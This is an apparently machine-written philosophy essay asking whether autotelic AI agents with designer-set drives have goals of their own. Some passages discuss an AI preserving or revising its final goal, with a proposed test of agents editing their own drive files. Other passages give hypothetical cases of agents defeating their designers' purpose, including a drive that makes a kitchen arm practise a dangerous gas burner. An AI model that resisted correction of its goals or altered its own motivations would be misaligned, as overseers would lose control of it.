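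Read strictly, the condition makes someone who helps a stranger purely for the stranger's sake less autonomous than the butcher. In his 2011 slides, Castelfranchi accepts that people occasionally adopt goals altruistically, and adds that being self-motivated doesn't mean being selfish. Counting the wish to help as one of the helper's own goals would avoid the problem, but then almost any adopted goal would meet the condition.

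MAGELLAN comes close to meeting the condition. If an experimenter adds "grow a cucumber" to its list, it selects that goal more often when it predicts progress on it, and otherwise tries it only in the share of attempts chosen at random. IMAGINE has no such filter and adds every sentence its partner speaks to its known goals. Voyager has no filter either, and could not decline the four tasks the experimenters gave it in a new world, so it had motivational autonomy at most while it was exploring freely.

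Castelfranchi expects such mixed results because he treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from someone, in some context, with respect to some goal. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) lists goal autonomy as one of several kinds, alongside independence and discretion. IMAGINE, for example, depends on its partner for water, but the partner never told it to grow a plant.

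*Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post about a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, presents autonomy as generating new goals as means to the goals one already has. On this view, an invented goal can serve the drive and still be the agent's own. If learning progress is the arm's own goal and opening the drawer yields progress, then the drawer goal is the arm's own because it serves that first goal.

The question is then whether the drive itself belongs to the arm. Castelfranchi's slides list several origins of goals, including evolution, motives that a designer built in, and goals that someone wrote in from outside without giving the agent a real choice. A line of code that favours progress could fit either of the last two.

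### The drive as the source of autonomy

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) define an object as anything with features and possible actions. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal. For example, a cup holding someone's coffee is that person's agent, while an unused cup is only an object. The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own.

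Luck and d'Inverno end the chain with motivations. They define a goal as a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals, and it describes no such state. Greed is a motivation, for instance, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce. Motivations are "non-derivative", meaning that the agent doesn't derive them from anything else, as it derives its goals from them. The condition is then simple:

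autonomous agent = object + at least one goal + at least one motivation.

An agent either meets this condition or doesn't. Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally sets itself goals of fitting tyres to cars, but it generates a goal to recharge when its power runs low and to pause when it might overheat. They call the robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its situation.

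This definition suits autotelic agents well. "Drawer open" is a goal because it describes a state of the kitchen, while a preference for learning progress doesn't describe a state and so counts as a motivation. Agent57's setting "weigh novelty heavily", which was awkward to classify as a goal, is also a motivation. Luck and d'Inverno left open how motivations generate goals, and a goal sampler is one way to do this.

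A fixed drive is compatible with goal autonomy because it ends the chain of goals borrowed from other agents. *Autonomy*, a later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, describes an agent as having a fixed range of motivations that can be regarded as innate, and includes curiosity among its examples. These motivations can still vary in strength, as hunger does between meals.

By this standard, Goal GAN, MAGELLAN and OMNI all have goal autonomy. IMAGINE picks goals uniformly at random and makes new ones by swapping words according to a rule, and it is hard to find a desire or preference in either process. The definition may therefore exclude the system that comes closest to inventing goals.

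It also admits some doubtful cases. The factory robot's "achievement" is fitting tyres, which looks like the factory owner's purpose relabelled. If "non-derivative" only means that nothing else inside the robot explains the motivation, a designer can satisfy the condition by making any purpose the robot's top-level motivation. If it means that the motivation didn't come from anyone else, no designed agent qualifies.

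### Endorsing one's own motives

Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will is about the desires people have about their own desires. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be the one that moves them to act. In Frankfurt's account, someone has free will if they can bring the desires that move them into line with these volitions.

Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts. One hates the craving and wishes another desire would win. Another is glad of the craving and would want it back if it faded. The third has the craving but doesn't care which desire wins, and Frankfurt calls such a creature a "wanton". All three may take the drug, so it may be impossible to tell them apart by their behavior.

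An autotelic agent also has two levels. Its sampler selects which goal will move the policy, much as a second-order volition favours one desire over another. But the policy pursues whatever goal it receives, so the arm can never be in the position of the unwilling addict. The arm is a wanton with respect to its drive, because the drive ranks the goals but nothing in the arm assesses the drive.

Language-model agents are harder to classify because they can write about their own motives. An island agent that had read that it was curious could easily write that it was glad to be. That note would count as endorsement only if it affected what the agent did. Cloos and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by deleting single beliefs from agents' files. An experimenter could look for an agent that had come to disapprove of one of its habits, delete the disapproval and see whether the habit returned.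 Agent 10's cancelled juggling record doesn't show such disapproval, because the agent was judging a result rather than its wish to set records.

Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, calls Frankfurt's account "structuralist" because it makes freedom depend on the agent's psychological structure at the time it acts. On this view, a drive written by a designer could still be the agent's own if the agent endorsed it. Cyr describes the popular objection that a brainwashed person could have the right structure. If someone had recently been brainwashed into thinking a terrible deed was the best course of action, many of us would deny that they acted freely, even if they wanted to have the desire they acted on.

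### Functional free will and Voyager

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some language-model agents already have free will in a functional sense. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explains that we judge this from the outside, and that something has free will if we must assume it makes free choices to understand its behaviour.

The three conditions behind this test come from the philosopher Christian List. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, states them as follows:

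1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: those states make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would still have acted.

For List, a system meets the conditions if we can't explain its behaviour without describing it in these terms. This excludes a thermostat. It also excludes a simple chess computer, because a fixed rule that takes each position to the next explains its moves just as well as saying that it chooses them.

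Martela applies the three conditions to Voyager and to "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He says such agents create goals, break them into plans and refine their tactics from feedback. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he finds that both seem to meet all three.

Voyager might well have goal autonomy. If it sets itself the goal of making a stone shovel, that goal explains why it then gathers stone and sticks, though it could have proposed other tasks with the same inventory. It would have written a different program if it had chosen to make a bucket. It would still have tried to make the shovel if it had been standing a few blocks away.

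One objection is that a computer's state fixes what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete description of the hardware may leave only one next step, while a description of the player's inventory and aims leaves several. Kokko objects that if several choices are possible at the higher level, the agent loses control, because a choice that could go either way looks random. This applies to Voyager if only GPT-4's random selection of words decides between the shovel and the bucket. Kokko still thinks List's idea can be refined. MacBride (2023) argues in *Choice Paralysis* that List's accounts of the first two conditions don't adequately explain how an agent has free will.

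Another objection is that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. The island agents, for example, received an automatic request to continue whenever they stopped. List answers that a system may have free will only while it is active, much as an animal's agency is suspended while it hibernates.

None of this shows that Voyager is too unpredictable or too predictable to qualify. Much of its route through the game is predictable, but List points out that his friends can also predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink. An explanation of Voyager's behavior that worked equally well without mentioning goals or choices would count against it.

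The three conditions are a poor test of goal autonomy because they don't depend on who set the goal. Voyager meets them just as well when an experimenter tells it to make a compass. List's example of a system that takes initiative is a military drone with orders to watch a coastline, and he also thinks corporations can have free will. So even if Martela is right about Voyager, his verdict doesn't distinguish an agent that invents its goals from one that carries out instructions intelligently.

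Martela and List also differ on blame. Martela thinks his result makes it more possible to blame an AI agent, as we blame a dog that attacks a child, though the developer remains mainly responsible. List thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought.

### Changing one's final goal

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, objects that engineers use "autonomy" in a weak sense, applying it to systems such as self-driving cars, which select their manoeuvres but not their purpose. In philosophy, following Kant, autonomy means giving oneself the law, so a fully autonomous agent decides for itself what its goal or principle of action will be. An agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal is therefore not fully autonomous. A person who leaves politics to devote themselves to their family because they now see things differently would meet the definition.

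Totschnig is arguing against what he calls the finality argument, which he finds in the work of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others:

1. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. So a rational agent never changes its final goal.

Bostrom's illustration is an AI whose goal is to make paper clips and which keeps that goal however intelligent it becomes. People seem to change their final goals, but defenders of the argument reply that human motives are muddled and include no truly final goal. Totschnig grants that this is probably true in some cases.

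His main objection is that goals depend on the agent's understanding of the world, partly because that understanding affects what the goals mean. For example, if making paper clips has used up all the paper and all the people, it is unclear whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip. Technical definitions don't remove the problem, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. An instruction about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released, would puzzle anyone today.

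The other way is through validity. Totschnig argues that a general intelligence would know that a goal is valid only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt the goals it considered valid, whatever its designers had specified.

The point about meaning is convincing, but it is odd to call every reinterpretation autonomy. Suppose the kitchen arm learns its own test for a tidy counter and ranks goals by progress. If the test becomes more lenient, the arm's measured success might jump from 0.2 to 0.8 even though it moves as before. The drive would treat that 0.6 increase as progress and send the arm back to tidying. The arm's preferences would have changed while the formula stayed the same, but it would be strange to say the arm had decided anything.

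The argument from validity has a larger gap, because an agent could understand that nothing justifies its goal and still pursue it. Totschnig calls the argument incontrovertible, but Bostrom holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that the finality argument fails, but her reason is different: the argument requires a perfect reasoner, and no agent can have a perfect model of the world. An agent might therefore change its final goal by accident. It might also do so deliberately if it chose actions by some method other than maximising expected value, as agents with limited time or a dislike of risk may do.

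Dennis also doubts that a fixed final goal rules out full autonomy. She imagines a system whose top-level aim is to serve humanity and which picks lower goals accordingly, making paper clips until there are enough and then switching to something else. Totschnig would presumably say that this system isn't fully autonomous, because its top-level aim never changes. Dennis thinks that many people would still call it fully autonomous, and that philosophers haven't settled the matter. Her system has the same two levels as an autotelic agent, a fixed aim and the changing goals chosen under it.

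Goal GAN, MAGELLAN and OMNI clearly do not meet Totschnig's definition of goal autonomy. But the finality argument doesn't explain why their drives stay fixed, because it is about an agent that could change its final goal and chooses not to. None of the kitchen arm's actions affects its drive, and it has no means of considering a change, so it never faces this choice.

A language-model agent might be able to remove its own intrinsic drive. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues built could write files in the folder containing its source code. If the instruction to be curious were in one of those files, such an agent could in principle delete that instruction. Voyager has less room to change its drive, because GPT-4 cannot edit its prompt.

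Each side of this dispute says the other pictures AI wrongly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against imagining AI as human, and Totschnig warns against imagining future systems as similar to today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's article, thinks the discussion rests on the assumption that we should project the right image of ourselves onto future AI, and asks whether that aim is meaningful.

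### Whether only living things have their own goals

A stricter view comes from theoretical biology. In *What is Agency?*, Virenque and Mossio (2023) propose that the basic feature of a natural agent is that the whole and its parts determine each other. A cell's membrane, for example, holds its chemistry together, and that chemistry rebuilds the membrane. In their account, this feature distinguishes living beings from artefacts and machines. Keith Farnsworth, whom List quotes, similarly wrote in 2017 that the main obstacle to free will in robots is that they aren't "a Kantian whole", a self-producing system of this kind.

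The view explains well why a bacterium swimming towards sugar seems to have a stake in reaching it, while a thermostat has no stake in the room's temperature. If the bacterium fails often enough, it stops existing. Goal GAN's ant doesn't build or repair its legs, and it is no worse off if it never moves. Voyager's character in the game can starve, but GPT-4 loses nothing when the character dies. On this view, then, none of the autotelic agents described here has goal autonomy.

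People's more unusual goals are a problem for this view. Someone who fasts to death for a cause acts against their own survival, yet the goal seems as much theirs as any other. A defender can answer that only a living body can have goals of its own, including ones that harm it. But then self-maintenance is required for having goals at all and doesn't help decide which goals are one's own.

*Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* gives a milder definition, in which a system behaves autonomously when it adjusts its interaction with the environment to keep certain essential variables within the limits of viability. It treats this regulation as separate from metabolism, the chemistry by which an organism builds itself. A robot like the one Luck and d'Inverno describe, which recharges when its power is low, might therefore qualify if a flat battery counts as a threat to its viability. An agent that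 only seeks learning progress would still not qualify, because it has no such variable to protect.

Another reply is that the biological view is about bodies, not goals. List's conditions don't mention what a system is made of, so they can apply to corporations. If two agents chose, defended and revised their goals in exactly the same way, but only one repaired its own parts, it isn't obvious why that difference should determine whether an agent's goals were its own.

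### Disagreements about words and about facts

The table sets the conditions next to their results.

| Source | Condition | Agents with a fixed drive | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | Adopts others' goals only when they serve its own | MAGELLAN mostly passes; IMAGINE and Voyager fail | A step at which the agent could decline a goal |
| Luck and d'Inverno | Generates goals from motivations that are not derived | Pass if the drive ranks goals | Removing the drive |
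| Frankfurt | Can bring the desires that move it into line with its wishes about them | The kitchen arm fails; language-model agents are an open case | An agent that assesses its drive and acts on the assessment |
| Martela | We must assume free choice to understand it | Voyager passes, according to Martela | An equally good explanation without goals or choices |
| Totschnig | Decides its own final goal | Fail | An agent that revises its drive as it learns |
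| Virenque and Mossio | Its parts and the whole determine each other | Fail | A machine that produces and maintains itself |

Some of these disagreements are only about how to define autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno could accept everything Totschnig might say about how MAGELLAN works and still call it autonomous, because a standing preference ranks its goals. Totschnig would not call it autonomous because that preference can't change, and no experiment could decide between the two definitions.

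Other disagreements depend on what an agent can do, and experimenters could check several of them.

- **Whether it can refuse a goal.** An experimenter could ask an island agent to spend its hour sorting cubes by size. An agent that always complied would fail Castelfranchi's condition, however inventive it was when left alone. One that sometimes declined, and did so more often when the task clashed with a project of its own, would have something like his filter.
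- **Whether it protects or revises its drive.** The experimenter could put the instruction to be curious in a file that the agent may edit, then change the instruction and see whether the agent restores it. The finality argument predicts that a rational agent would defend its final goal, while Totschnig expects a general intelligence to revise its goal as its understanding grows. A second file with a trivial instruction, such as a favourite colour, would show whether the agent simply edits whatever it can. The test would miss any part of the drive that is in the model's weights.
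- **Whether the meaning of its drive shifts.** The same model could rank the same list of goals by how interesting they are, before and after 30 hours on the island. If the ranking changed in ways that followed from what the agent had learned, Totschnig's point about meaning would apply to it.
- **Whether we need to assume that it chooses.** Two teams could try to predict Voyager's next hundred actions. One would know its current goal, and the other would have only statistics on its past actions and surroundings. If the second team did as well as the first, Martela's case for Voyager would be much weaker.

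Reading the kitchen arm's code is enough to establish that it can't refuse a goal someone types in and that it has no operation for judging or changing its drive.

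## Whether a drive set by a designer rules out autonomy

Someone who accepted none of these definitions might still deny that the kitchen arm's goals are its own, simply because somebody else wrote its drive. This argument from origin has three premises:

1. Someone other than the agent installed its drive.
2. The agent's invented goals flow from the drive.
3. Goals that flow from something another party installed are not the agent's own.

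It follows that the invented goals are not the agent's own, however varied they are.

When a drive is written as a formula, a designer has plainly installed it. Gaven and colleagues, for example, chose absolute learning progress as MAGELLAN's drive. Language-model agents are a less clear case. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.1, but the model's habit of theorising about its own nature when it had no task looks more like a side effect of training than something anyone installed.

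The claim that goals come from the drive is also somewhat too strong. IMAGINE doesn't rank goals at all, and where a drive does rank them, the result also depends on the surroundings. The same preference for progress would lead an agent to drawers in a kitchen and to carrots in Little-Zoo. But the argument needs only a weaker claim, that goals come from the drive in the way a person's choice of soup for dinner comes from hunger, even though it also depends on what is in the cupboard.

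The argument against autonomy depends mostly on the claim that an agent's goals can't be its own if they come from a drive set by another party. People didn't choose their hunger or their curiosity either. If evolution counts as "another party", the claim implies that nobody has goals of their own, so it doesn't distinguish machines from people. If only beings with intentions count, the claim doesn't apply to people, but its defender has to explain why somebody else's intention makes such a difference.

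### Searching for a drive

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated the comparison with evolution. They separated fitness F, which measures how well an agent's whole life went, from reward r, the signal that the agent learns from while it lives. A search then looks for

best reward = the r that gives the highest average F(h),

where h is the life history of an agent that learns with reward r in a randomly chosen environment.

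In one experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stopped its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The corners holding food and water varied from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn where to go.

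Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward per step is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one, which ignores thirst, included a penalty of this kind. The penalty also had to be the right size, because some rewards made the agent put so much effort into avoiding thirst that it didn't eat often enough.

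The difference can be much larger. A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated bird three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. The bird could see the worm only on reaching it, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The candidate rewards had the form

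reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation.

| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| For eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck because it expected food where it had found food before. The best reward the search found is very close to a novelty drive, since an action the bird hasn't taken for 50 steps earns about 0.97, while eating adds only 0.147.

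A reward that measures only fitness does badly here because the agent has a poor model of its world. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do better by valuing descendants directly. Schmidtz's point therefore applies to agents with less understanding, which do better with other goals, such as eating. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness.

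These results count against one version of the argument from origin, in which the agent inherits the purpose its drive was installed to serve. The thirst penalty exists because it served fitness, but the agent learns to avoid thirst. The results don't affect another version, in which the aversion to thirst isn't the agent's own, whatever purpose it served.

The researchers partly guided the searches by choosing the measure of fitness and the list of possible rewards. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes closer to natural evolution because its rewards change as simulated agents are born and die, though people still wrote the simulation. Too much food stopped the evolution of rewards, while scarcer food led to smaller rewards for movement.

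### Dennett's robot

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the comparison with evolution with a thought experiment in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. A person wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until then only in a hibernation chamber, which needs power and protection for four hundred years. A well-placed building might be enough, but the site could become unsafe or its supplies run out, so the person designs a robot to carry the chamber around.

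The sleeper can't instruct the robot or foresee what it will encounter, so the robot has to find energy, judge risks, deal with other robots that carry their own sleepers, and set itself new goals as circumstances change. It might even act against the sleeper's interests, for example if another robot persuaded it to put some other cause first.

The robot's purposes are borrowed in the sense that they all go back to the sleeper's wish to survive. Dennett argues that ours are borrowed in the same way. As amahury summarises his view in *review the myth of original intentionality*, people are in effect artifacts too, because natural selection shaped us as "survival machines" for our genes. So if borrowed purposes aren't real ones, we have no real purposes either. Looking back on the essay in *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was astonished that philosophers had dismissed this idea as too radical,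 since nobody disputes the biology, only its importance.

Dennett's subject was intentionality, the capacity of a mental state to be about something, and autonomy requires more than that. A conscript who digs a trench under orders really intends to dig it, but we may still doubt that the goal is his own. The thought experiment gives good reason to think that a designed agent can have real purposes, but it doesn't establish that those purposes are autonomous.

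### Short and long leashes

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich accepts that people are vehicles for their genes but argues that we can define our own goals. He distinguishes creatures by how closely their genes control them. Blackmore explains in a review of the book, also titled *The Robot's Rebellion*, that a bacterium is on a short leash because its genes may specify exactly what it does in given circumstances, much as a driver controls a car. Engineers can't control a Mars explorer that way because signals take too long to arrive, so they have to give it general goals and enough intelligence to work out the rest. Human genes have us on a similarly long leash.

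When genes control an organism's behavior only loosely, the organism's goals can conflict with the spread of its genes. A review of the book in Prospect gives the example of contraception, which lets people pursue sexual pleasure while preventing the reproduction that the pleasure evolved to promote.

This is a limited sort of independence, because people who use contraception are still satisfying the drive that evolution gave them. Someone who keeps to a diet despite being hungry goes against the drive itself. An autotelic agent could do something like what contraception users do. If the kitchen arm in the earlier example deliberately lost and regained its skill with the drawer, it would satisfy its drive while defeating its designer's purpose. But it couldn't do what the dieter does, because it has no other motive to set against the drive.

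Blackmore agrees with much of Stanovich's analysis but asks why anyone should side with the vehicle. She doesn't believe in an inner self that could rebel, and she thinks one might just as rationally put the whole ecosystem or great works of science first. Stanovich denies that there is a neutral standpoint. In his view, people use some of their goals and beliefs to criticise the rest and gradually reorganise the whole. If he is right, autonomy depends on what an agent can do with its goals now, even if its first goals came from outside it.

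### What a designer does that evolution doesn't

A defender of the argument from origin can reply that the comparison with evolution is misleading. Unlike evolution, a designer intends the agent to have a certain drive, foresees some of what it will do and can rewrite the drive later.

Foresight is the weakest of these differences for autotelic agents, because a designer can know an agent's drive without knowing which goals it will invent. CARL's designers couldn't list the patterns it would produce, and the designers of the island didn't know that a block thrown in mid-jump flies higher.

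The power to rewrite the drive is more important, but it has little to do with where the drive came from. An engineer could gain access to a drive that evolved without a designer and edit it every day, or could write and install a drive and then permanently lose access to it.

The remaining issue is intention, which philosophers of free will have examined through cases of manipulation. They use these cases to debate compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even in a deterministic world, where past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

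### Pereboom's four cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out an argument by Derk Pereboom that compares four people who each commit a murder:

1. Manipulators stimulate the person's brain and cause every decision from moment to moment.
2. Manipulators program the person long before the murder, and a seemingly normal life then leads up to it.
3. Strong indoctrination from early childhood shapes the person into a murderer.
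4. The person grows up normally in a deterministic world.

All four people meet the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility, such as acting on motives one endorses. Pereboom holds that the person with the stimulated brain isn't responsible, and he finds no relevant difference between that case and the programmed one, or between programming and indoctrination. He argues that the best explanation for why these three aren't responsible is that causes beyond their control determined what they did. This is also true of the person with the normal upbringing, so he concludes that this person isn't responsible either.

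Anyone who uses Pereboom's argument to deny autonomy to the kitchen arm also has to deny it to people in a deterministic world. Programming a person at a distance resembles writing an agent's drive, so Pereboom may seem to support the argument from origin. But his conclusion depends on the claim that it doesn't matter whether a manipulator or ordinary causes produced the person's character.

### Mele's zygote

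In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, only the beginning of the person's life is unusual. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011) quotes the story. Diana, who has extraordinary knowledge of her deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg, with the right atoms to develop into Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up healthy, self-controlled and good at deliberating. After thirty years he thinks carefully and decides to do what Diana planned.

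The argument has two premises. The first is that Ernie is neither free nor responsible, because of the way Diana made his zygote. The second is that there is no significant difference between his origin and that of any normal person in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that nobody in such a universe is free or responsible.

Mele defends the comparison by imagining a second universe in which blind forces produce an identical zygote and Ernie lives the same life. Ernie has no say in what produced him in either universe, so the difference in cause shouldn't affect his freedom.

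Kearns objects that the argument needs an explanation of why Ernie isn't free, and that it fails on either of two explanations. If Ernie isn't free because prior causes determined his actions, the argument assumes its conclusion. If he isn't free because Diana manipulated him, perhaps by making him her tool, the argument doesn't extend to normal people, because no one manipulated them in that way.

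This objection defends compatibilism, but it also gives the argument from origin its best chance of succeeding. If Ernie lacks freedom because he is someone's tool, a designed agent could lack autonomy while an evolved one has it. The defender would still need to say what makes an agent a tool. If it is only that another person had a plan for the agent, the two Ernies again differ only in what someone else thought. If it is that the other person continues to direct the agent, the objection is no longer about origin.

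Robots appear in this debate mainly as a comparison. Mele, as quoted by Kearns, offers one possible defence of the claim that Ernie isn't free. On this defence, Diana causes Ernie's behaviour much as, in Tomis Kapitan's words, "designers of robots program the responses of their machines to various stimuli". The comparison relies on the assumption that a programmed robot isn't free, so it can't prove that designed agents lack autonomy. It also fits autotelic agents poorly, because their designers program a drive and a way of learning, not a response to each stimulus.

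### How compatibilists reply

Some compatibilists accept that manipulated people can be free, a position philosophers often call a hard-line reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or another person's designs. For Frankfurt, freedom, like weight, depends only on a person's present condition.

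A soft-line reply denies that manipulation is like a normal upbringing. On this view, freedom is more like a sunburn, which must have the right history because a burn from a stove isn't a sunburn. Philosophers disagree about what the right history is:

- John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require people to have taken responsibility for the way they make decisions. They must see that their actions affect the world and accept that others can hold them to moral expectations.
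- Ishtiyaque Haji requires values that people acquired in ways that allowed them to assess those values. If adults beat sweetness into a child, the child's later sweetness isn't authentic.
- Mele, who doesn't himself take sides on compatibilism, proposes that people must not have acquired values they can't give up in a way that bypassed their ability to evaluate them critically.

In Mele's version of the brainwashing objection, Beth wakes up with the values of a very different woman, Ann, and doesn't seem free when she acts on them.

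Demetriou argues in *The Soft-line Solution* that every workable reading of Pereboom's four cases has the same defect, and that soft-line replies together defeat Pereboom's argument. Pereboom replies to Fischer and Ravizza that manipulators could also cause people to take responsibility in the required way. A compatibilist would then have to accept that the manipulated person is free or add a further condition.

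Beth's case is closer to replacing an existing agent's drive than to designing a new agent's first one, because she already had values of her own for the brainwashing to replace. MAGELLAN's designers overrode nothing when they gave it a drive, since there was no agent before that. Designing a first drive is closer to Ernie's case. Mele similarly doubts that Diana manipulates Ernie at all, because Ernie doesn't exist when she makes the zygote.

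### One robot with four histories

Suppose a kitchen robot runs on a language model that can examine its own motives. It prefers tasks on which it is improving, and after thinking about this preference, it approves of it. The robot could have acquired its drive in four ways:

1. **Blind search.** Robots with random drives compete for power. Those that keep running produce slightly altered copies, and a preference for improvement spreads.
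2. **An engineer.** Someone writes exactly the same preference into the robot's code before switching it on.
3. **Weekly rewriting.** The engineer changes the drive every Monday, from improvement to tidiness to speed, and adjusts the robot so that it approves of each new drive.
4. **Revision by the robot.** The engineer writes the first drive, but the robot can replace it whenever it finds reasons to.

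The table applies each position to whether the drive is the robot's own. Pereboom, Frankfurt and Mele write about people, so in their rows we extend their positions to a machine. For Pereboom's row, we can assume the machine is deterministic.

| Position | Blind search | Engineer | Weekly rewriting | Revision by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from origin, if only intentional designers count | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
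| Pereboom | No | No | No | No |
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mele's condition on history | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |
| Totschnig | No | No | No | Yes |

The argument from origin rules out autonomy for a robot designed by an engineer but not for one produced by blind search, even if the two have the same code, think the same thoughts and would do the same things in every situation. They differ only in that somebody wanted one of them to turn out as it did. That seems too little to decide whether a goal is an agent's own. Dennett's comparison supports this view, since he treats purposes from a designer and purposes from natural selection as equally borrowed.

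Under Mele's condition, weekly rewriting rules out autonomy because the engineer bypasses the robot's ability to assess its motives. His verdict on the first two histories is less certain. Installing a drive at the start couldn't have bypassed an ability the robot didn't yet have, but the robot also never had the opportunity to give up the drive.

Rewriting the drive also affects what the robot can do. On Wednesday it might plan to spend a month learning to bake bread, but by the following Monday it no longer cares about improving. This would also concern Michael Bratman, who thinks people govern themselves partly through plans that connect their present with their past and future. The case is hardest for Frankfurt's view, because if approving of a drive is enough to own it, the robot owns a new drive every week even though the engineer also supplies the approval.

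Totschnig holds that a robot is fully autonomous only if it can revise its drive. A strict defender of the view that a designer-set drive rules out autonomy could answer that the engineer also installed whatever leads the robot to revise it, but a person can likewise use what their parents taught them to reject their parents' ambitions.

The case is harder if the engineer has Diana's foresight and gives the robot the power to revise its drive, knowing that it will think carefully and keep the original. The robot would then satisfy Mele's condition on history, but so does Ernie, whom Mele invented to show why someone might doubt that such conditions are enough.

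## What designers can predict and control

Designers of autotelic agents know the drive they wrote, but they lack Diana's foresight about which goals the agent will set itself. They have to infer those goals from the drive and work out how to prevent the harmful ones.

Designers can make some fairly specific predictions from a drive for learning progress. The kitchen arm will move on from goals it has mastered, return to skills it is losing and, apart from random attempts, leave impossible goals alone. But these predictions concern the order and timing of practice, and they hold whatever the goals are. A preference for progress fixes only the form of a robot's behaviour and not its content, a distinction between design rules that Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) draw in *Acceptable Misalignment*.

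### A harmful skill and a harmless one

Suppose the arm has four possible goals: the mug it has mastered, the shelf it can't reach, the drawer, and turning on a gas burner with nobody watching. It picks goals by the same rule as before, making a fifth of its choices at random. The numbers are again invented.

| What has happened | Progress on drawer | Absolute progress on burner | Attempts at drawer | Attempts at burner |
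|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills rise from 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 45% | 45% |
| The burner skill rises faster, from 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 37% | 53% |
| A child lock cuts success at the burner from 0.80 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 28% | 62% |

In the first row, the drive ranks the two skills equally because the formula doesn't account for gas. The third row is worse because the safety measure itself makes the arm practise the burner more. Absolute progress counts losing a skill as well as gaining one, so the arm returns to the lock. A lock that the arm could never open would solve this, but only after the earlier successes had dropped out of the measurement.

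Someone who knew the arm's goals, its competence on each one and how fast it learns could predict reasonably well, for a while, what it would practice. Language-model agents are harder to predict. Nobody could have known from the island agents' identical starting files that one of them would spend most of its time drawing on the ground.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, report an even wider spread between societies of agents. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days with the same roles and rules. Four towns each used a single language model, and the fifth used a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable government by vote to the collapse of the population. This is only indirect evidence about self-set goals, because the agents had assigned roles, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and had to maintain resources that ran down. Chance may also explain some of the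 difference, since there was only one town per condition. But the same model behaved differently alongside other models, so watching an agent alone may not show how it will behave among others.

### Where a designer can intervene

If the drive doesn't settle the content of the goals, designers have to control it somewhere else, or change the drive.

Restricting the goal space rules out whole classes of goals. Goal GAN's ant can't aim to kick anyone, because its goals are pairs of coordinates, which can't describe a kick. It can still knock over a vase on its way to a permitted point, because the goal specifies only where the ant ends up. The restriction also weakens as the goals become more expressive. A designer can keep the word "burner" out of IMAGINE's vocabulary, but a language model can describe a lit burner in many other ways.

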